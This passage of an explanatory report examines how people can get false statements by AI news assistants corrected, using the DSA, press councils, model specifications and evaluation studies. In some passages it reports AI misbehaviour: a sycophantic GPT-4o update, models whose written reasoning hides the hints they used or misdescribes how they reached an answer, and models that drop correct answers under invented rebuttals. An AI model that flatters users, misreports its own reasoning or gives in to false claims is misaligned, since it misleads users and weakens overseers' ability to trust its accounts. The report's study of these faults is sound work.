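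Those rules mostly address risk across the whole service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists risk assessments, measures to reduce risks, independent audits and data access for researchers. OpenAI will have to consider its effect on media diversity, which should include how it cites news organisations. This could improve answers in general, but it gives the deputy treasurer no decision on her own complaint.

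It is unclear whether she is entitled to one, because the DSA divides intermediaries into three types, including hosting services, without saying where search engines belong. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that search engines are hosting services because they store people's queries to work properly, and that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform. They acknowledge that scholars haven't reached a consensus. OpenAI already offers a form for reports under the hosting rules, so she can at least submit a report. Under the law, the report should give the item's exact location, such as a web address, but her sentence has none unless the resident creates a public link to his conversation.

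The Munich judges held that an overview was Google's own statement, so Google couldn't claim the protection the DSA gives to hosts. This helped the publishers. But if an answer is the developer's own statement rather than a user's post, a procedure for handling users' posts may not apply to it. A person in her position could end up with a stronger case in court but a weaker right to a reply from the complaints department.

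### Press councils

Press councils are cheaper and quicker than courts, but they can deal only with outlets that have accepted their authority. Britain's largest, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, takes complaints about the newspapers and magazines that have signed a contract with it. The German Press Council relies on publishers who commit to its code. None of the large AI developers has joined either body. The United States has had no national press council since 1984.

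If the deputy treasurer lived in Britain and the local paper belonged to the scheme, she could therefore complain about the paper, which got the story right, but not about the assistant. But if a member newspaper ran the assistant on its own website, the council would presumably treat a false answer there as the paper's own work, though nobody has yet brought a case to test this.

### What there is to correct

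When an editor corrects an online article, everyone who opens the page afterwards gets the new version. A developer has no such page, so it has to change what the system is likely to generate next time. The Munich publishers' screenshots show why this is difficult, since the overviews of 20 and 26 January made much the same accusations in different words.

The variation makes complaints hard to verify. Suppose the assistant generates "charged" in one answer out of twenty. An employee who tries the resident's question ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the word, and he may honestly reply that he can't reproduce the problem. Checking that a fix has worked takes far more tries. To be 95% confident that the error now turns up less than once in a hundred answers, he would need about 300 answers in a row without it, and he would have tested only one wording of the question.

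The developer, or the company that runs the search index, can intervene at several points, and which intervention helps depends on where the error came from.

The easiest fix is to edit the source article. In the deputy treasurer's case, the paper has no error to correct, but the editor could add "Police have not charged her" to the first paragraph, where the software is likely to pick it up. This would be a favour to the developer and might help human readers too. It wouldn't change other websites, and it wouldn't work if the model ignored the passage it was given.

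Changing the index helps when the search went wrong, as it did in most of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified. The company could remove the botched rewrite or fetch a fresh copy of a corrected story. If it blocks the whole website, it also loses that site's accurate stories. But even a perfect index wouldn't have prevented the error if the model had the paper's correct story and still generated "charged".

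The developer could instead add a filter that blocks any answer with the deputy treasurer's name near the word "charged". Companies like filters because they can work within hours. After some AI Overviews went wrong in May 2024, 9to5Google quoted Google as saying it had "worked quickly to address these issues", removing some responses and improving its algorithms to prevent others. But a filter for "charged" would miss "faces charges", "indicted" and the same claim in Spanish. It would also catch other people who share her name, as happened in 2024 when ChatGPT blocked a handful of names. If police did charge her in June, the assistant couldn't report it until somebody remembered to remove the filter. A program that compared each accusation with the retrieved story would avoid most of these problems, but it would miss errors in the story itself.

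Retraining sounds the most thorough, and noyb wants it for Holmen. Developers retrain or adjust their models regularly, but not usually for one person. Researchers have also found ways to edit a single fact inside a model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues changed a few of a model's internal numbers so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), by Roi Cohen and colleagues, found that such edits often didn't carry over to related facts. But the model probably never stored a fact about the deputy treasurer. It was following a general pattern in crime stories, which no engineer can delete without making the model worse at reporting real charges. Extra training could make the model more careful with police stories in general, but that would help officials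 in future stories more than it would help her.

### Telling the resident

None of these repairs reaches the man who read the answer on Wednesday morning. In one respect a developer is better placed than a newspaper to reach him, though people often treat the failure as a fact about the technology. A newspaper doesn't know who read Tuesday's edition, but OpenAI keeps a user's saved conversations until he deletes them, according to its privacy policy. The false sentence is therefore probably still in the resident's account, along with a way to contact him.

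A search for the accusation would miss some of the people who saw it. Temporary chats disappear within 30 days, and some people use assistants without an account. Other readers may have got the accusation in different words, which a simple text search could miss. People could also fairly object to a company searching private conversations for a stranger's name. But OpenAI already runs automated systems to find content that breaks its rules, and a narrow search for one accusation, with no employee reading the results, seems less intrusive. The company could then add a note to each conversation it found, saying that the earlier answer was wrong and that police had not charged her.

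For her, such a note could be better than a newspaper correction, because it would go only to people who had seen the accusation. But it wouldn't create a public record. Anyone can read a newspaper's corrections and notice that it keeps getting crime stories wrong or takes a month to admit its errors. If a developer fixes an answer quietly, the next person its assistant wrongly describes as charged can't find out that this has happened before. The developer could publish its corrections without the names, giving the type of error and the dates of the complaint and the repair. That would have helped the Munich publishers' lawyers, who were still trying to find out where to send the letter on 2 February.

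## Whether rules for the model's behaviour can replace a standards desk

If reporters follow the standards desk's rule on the word "charged", they avoid the error that would send the deputy treasurer looking for an editor. Developers try to prevent errors in a similar way, by training their models to follow the written rules in a behaviour specification.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

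OpenAI has revised its specification, the Model Spec, at least twice since the version of 27 October 2025. In that version, OpenAI (2025) lists sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the risks it wants to reduce, and this describes the deputy treasurer's case very well. The Model Spec says the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources for factual questions. On disputed subjects, it should describe the significant views fairly, give each one space according to how widely it is accepted and the evidence for it, and avoid taking an editorial stance. It should cite sources "when appropriate", and it should never avoid a subject just because it is controversial.

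OpenAI also tells the model not to lie, either by intentionally saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding something important. The word "charged" broke the softer instruction to focus on accuracy, but it probably wasn't a lie, since nobody intended to deceive the resident.

In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. This could help with questions such as "why did they charge the treasurer?", a kind GPT-5 handled badly in the February 2026 test.

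Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the highest rules, which mostly concern serious harm. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), users and companies that build on OpenAI's models can override these defaults with an explicit instruction. A company could therefore run a news assistant with a political slant, and its users might not know. For ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose.

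Web pages that the model retrieves normally have no authority to give it instructions. If the local editor wrote "AI assistants must not say that she was charged" above his story, the model should generally ignore the instruction, though it could still use any facts he added.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is written mainly for the model to read, whereas OpenAI writes mainly for people. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement in Claude to giving it strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest, express no more confidence than the evidence supports, and give balanced information on contested political questions. When Claude helps a journalist, it should handle sourcing and fact-checking as an exemplary journalist would. The resident isn't a journalist, so only the general passages about honesty and careful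 work apply to him.

Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and that they make most sense when errors are serious enough to make predictability critical. Accusing a named person of a crime seems to be such a case. Even newspapers that leave much to a reporter's judgement tend to have a firm rule about using the word "charged".

### Who may change the rules and who judges a breach

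Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from many departments approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, and about 1,000 people in OpenAI's pilot studies reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. The company has made the text and a set of test questions free for anyone to reuse, but it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wouldn't publish a blog post about every update. At Anthropic, Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution, with contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. Anthropic expects to revise it and decides when to do so.

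Newspapers write their stylebooks in much the same way. Few let readers vote on them, and many don't publish them, so the developers are more open about their rules.

An outsider who thinks a model has broken a rule has fewer options. She can send feedback. OpenAI says it treats training that teaches a model to depart from the Model Spec as a serious bug. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude doesn't behave as the company intended, for example in the system cards it publishes about its models. But neither company has a procedure for the deputy treasurer to complain that an answer broke a particular rule and get a decision.

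OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution together with case law, because general principles need rulings on messy cases. The document's many worked examples resemble rulings, but OpenAI chooses them, whereas people with a grievance bring cases to court. Standards editors, too, often write new rules soon after a reader complains.

### The case that a specification works as a standards manual

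A developer can apply a rule more consistently than a newspaper can. A reporter on deadline may forget the manual's rule on police interviews, and a new reporter may never have read it. Once a developer has successfully trained the rule into a model, every user of that model benefits, including residents of towns whose newspapers never had a standards desk.

A developer can also test how well its model follows its rules on a scale that no newsroom could match with its reporters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations that OpenAI wrote to cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec. For each one, researchers approved a short note on what counted as following the rule. Another model then scored each response five times from 1 to 7, and OpenAI took the median, counting only a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the tests, GPT-5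 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests aren't weighted by importance or by how often people ask such things. GPT-5.4 Thinking's score therefore doesn't mean that it breaks the rules in 13% of news answers. The questions were also simple and everyday, and the researchers still planned to add tests of tool use, such as searching the web, which is how an assistant usually answers a question about the news. The automated grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score, so it was grading its own answers, something a newspaper wouldn't normally let a reporter do. This may not have made much difference, because OpenAI checked the grading against human judgements.

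*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 rules from the developers' own specifications and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It used the developers' own models as judges, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's other models judge it.

### The case that a manual needs an editor

OpenAI states that the Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product, but most of the errors in the February 2026 test arose in the search. A model that follows every rule can still write a false answer if the software gives it only an inaccurate rewrite of the local paper's story. A newspaper editor, by contrast, is responsible for the whole page, including the work of every department that contributed to it.

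Training doesn't always make a model follow its rules. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec: training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, it can't cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answer in training for the wrong reason may go wrong elsewhere. For example, a model trained on stories about celebrities might learn to avoid "charged" only in those stories, and still use it in one about a deputy treasurer.

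Even a very reliable rule would leave many people with complaints to handle. We assumed earlier that ChatGPT gets 25 million news questions a day. If one in a hundred concerns a named person and a crime, and the model follows its rule 99.9% of the time, it would still give 250 wrong answers a day about people in the deputy treasurer's position. A newspaper that made that many errors would need more staff to handle complaints, even if it had a good manual.

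OpenAI's experience with flattery shows how much rules for a model's behaviour depend on enforcement. By February 2025 its Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 25 April the company released a GPT-4o update so sycophantic that it began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal, which had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but trials with users looked good and OpenAI went ahead with the release. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

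People at OpenAI enforced the right standard within days because a very large number of users had complained publicly about the same fault. Defenders of specifications can point out that OpenAI had already written the standard down, and that most newspapers would have been slower. But one wrong word about an official in a small town wouldn't cause that kind of outcry, so somebody has to be responsible for reading the official's complaint.

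### The SPJ duties, one at a time

Judged by the duties in the SPJ Code, a model can do a fair amount of an editor's work while somebody is talking to it, but it can't start a conversation with the deputy treasurer or publish anything under the company's name.

| Duty | What the model can do in a conversation | What only the company can do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain choices | Show which passage it used, or admit that no passage supports "charged" | Explain why the assistant answers questions about suspects at all, and release its records of how an answer came about | Change one detail in the sources and see whether the explanation mentions it |
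| Answer questions about accuracy | Check the story again when the resident objects | Reply to the deputy treasurer, who has no conversation to object in | Object to right and wrong answers alike, and time the company's replies |
| Admit and correct mistakes prominently | Withdraw "charged" in the same conversation | Fix later answers, tell earlier readers and publish a record | After a correction, ask again from other accounts |
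| Expose unethical conduct | Report criticism of its own developer | Publish its own failures and protect employees who reveal them | Ask about scandals at the developer and at its rivals |
| Meet the standards expected of others | Treat its developer's claims as sceptically as a rival's | Open its answers to outside checks | Swap the companies' names in the same story and compare the answers |

A model can do very little to expose unethical conduct. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should write a critique of OpenAI if a user requests one. That is a good rule, but the critique will mostly repeat criticism that somebody else has already published, whereas a reporter who exposes her own newspaper reveals something new. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out, for now, reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because the company doesn't think Claude's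 judgement is good enough yet. This seems sensible, since a model that confuses a police interview with a charge isn't reliable enough to report people to the police. The duty to expose unethical conduct therefore falls on employees and outside journalists.

The duty to meet the standards expected of others is easier to test. A researcher could write a news story about a data leak, attribute the leak to OpenAI in one version and Google in another, and ask each company's assistant to summarise both. But a good result would be evidence only about the model. OpenAI expects users to check an answer before they share it, so people can fairly ask what OpenAI checks before showing it to them.

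### Whether a model can explain its own answer

If the resident asks the assistant why it wrote "charged", it will probably give a fluent explanation, but researchers have good reason to doubt that such explanations describe what happened inside the model.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were also longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't a sign of honesty.

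METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later gave models hints that were too complicated to use without working through them. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it reported that the models' written reasoning almost always showed they had used these hints. This is reassuring for difficult problems, but less so for the choice of a word like "charged", because a model can pick a likely word without working anything out.

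The resident would also be asking afterwards, and the model's explanation may not describe how it produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The answer was right, but the explanation came from what people usually write about addition.

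These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may explain themselves better. For a news answer, though, the company's logs are a more reliable explanation, because they record the search queries, the pages retrieved and the passages the model received. If the story with "questioned" in it was among those passages, an employee can show that the error arose after the search. The deputy treasurer should ask for those records before she asks the assistant for an explanation.

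### Whether a model holds on to a correct answer

An editor who gets a call about a story has to work out whether the caller is right. If he corrects everything anyone objects to, his corrections are worthless.

Aaron Fanous, Jacob Goldberg and colleagues tested how models handle objections in *SycEval* (2025), which the EBU and BBC cite in their toolkit. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed the answers with rebuttals of increasing strength, from a plain statement that the answer was wrong to an argument with an invented citation. The models changed their answers in about 58% of cases. They went from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in 14.7%. Rebuttals with citations were the most likely to make them abandon correct answers.

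The larger of those two figures is partly good news, because a resident who objects to "charged" has a decent chance of getting the sentence withdrawn. But the withdrawal is weaker evidence of an error than it appears, since the model might also withdraw a true sentence. Suppose the assistant correctly told the deputy treasurer's landlord that police had only questioned her, and he insisted that he had read about a charge in the paper. The assistant might apologise and agree with him.

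The study tested older models on medical questions, so its findings may not apply to news. The EBU and BBC found something similar in 2025, though they didn't set out to test for it. Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, and it answered yes, mainly against Canada and Mexico. Perplexity also answered yes when the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked, but named the European Union as the main target. The evaluators suspected that the answers depended on who seemed to be asking, but this evidence is only suggestive because the two assistants differ.

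A developer could directly test how a model handles complaints by disputing a thousand correct news answers and a thousand incorrect ones. The model should check the source each time, keep the correct answers and change the incorrect ones. A model that never changed its answers would keep all the correct ones but would be useless to anyone with a valid complaint.

### Whether a model notices a correction

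Scientific journals retract papers publicly when they turn out to be badly wrong, which makes them a convenient test of whether models notice corrections.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 high-profile papers, 30 times each. All of the papers had been retracted or had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or errors, and 190 of the papers got relatively high scores. The researchers then asked the model repeatedly whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, and it gave a positive answer about two-thirds of the time.

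That test relied on what a small model had learned in training, but tools that search the web have missed retractions too. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test of research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Perplexity cited 11 of them and Consensus, a search tool for scientific papers, cited 18, neither mentioning the retractions. Consensus later added better data on retractions and cited only five when the journalist tried again. The improvement came from the company's decision about what data to give its software, and no rule about truthfulness could have replaced that decision.

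News corrections are probably harder to catch than retracted papers, because researchers keep large databases of retractions but nothing comparable covers every local newspaper. Editors can mark a correction in a web page's code with a label from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that search engines already use, and a developer could have its software look for that label. Researchers could test the software fairly simply by collecting a hundred stories that newspapers had corrected, asking the assistant about each one an hour, a day and a week after the correction, and counting how often it gave the uncorrected version.

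A source can also go out of date without anyone correcting it. According to the EBU and BBC, Copilot told CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden hadn't joined. It accurately cited a CBC story from 2023. No correction would have helped, because the story was right when CBC published it.

### The EBU and BBC's criteria as a test

In their toolkit, the EBU and BBC set four criteria for a good answer to a news question. It should be accurate, including in its quotations. It should give the context people need and convey the right level of certainty. It should separate opinion from fact and make clear when a judgement is the assistant's own. And it should provide relevant, easy-to-open sources that support its key claims.

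The sentence about the deputy treasurer fails on accuracy and sourcing because it doesn't match the paper's story. An answer that correctly said "questioned" but left out her eleven colleagues could fail on context. The criteria can also catch small changes in wording. Spain's RTVE objected when ChatGPT said a French politician lacked "experience", where the source had said "preparation".

The EBU and BBC's criteria overlap a good deal with OpenAI's Model Spec but are stricter in places. OpenAI wants citations when appropriate, while the broadcasters want sources for every key claim. They also expect assistants to follow journalistic codes. ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case, although Norwegian outlets generally hadn't, because their press code protects children's identities. The name may well have been accurate, so a rule about truthfulness wouldn't have kept it out,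 but a standards desk in Oslo would have.

The toolkit is an imperfect test because journalists can disagree about whether a source is too partisan or a list of links too long, and the EBU and BBC don't claim that their list is definitive. But the toolkit's examples are specific enough that a developer could write test questions from them in an afternoon.

The larger gap concerns accountability. The EBU and BBC say people need sources to check because the answers involve "no direct human editorial oversight". They accept that assistants have no editor and leave the checking to the reader. None of their four criteria covers what should happen after an answer fails. An assistant could meet all four on Wednesday afternoon even if its developer ignored the deputy treasurer's complaint about that morning's answer.

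Testers could fill this gap with little extra work. When they found a serious error, they could report it through the ordinary form without saying they worked for a broadcaster. They could then record how long the company took to reply, whether the reply addressed the actual claim, and whether the error came back when they asked from a new account. The journalists in the 2025 study could have reported hundreds of seriously inaccurate answers this way.
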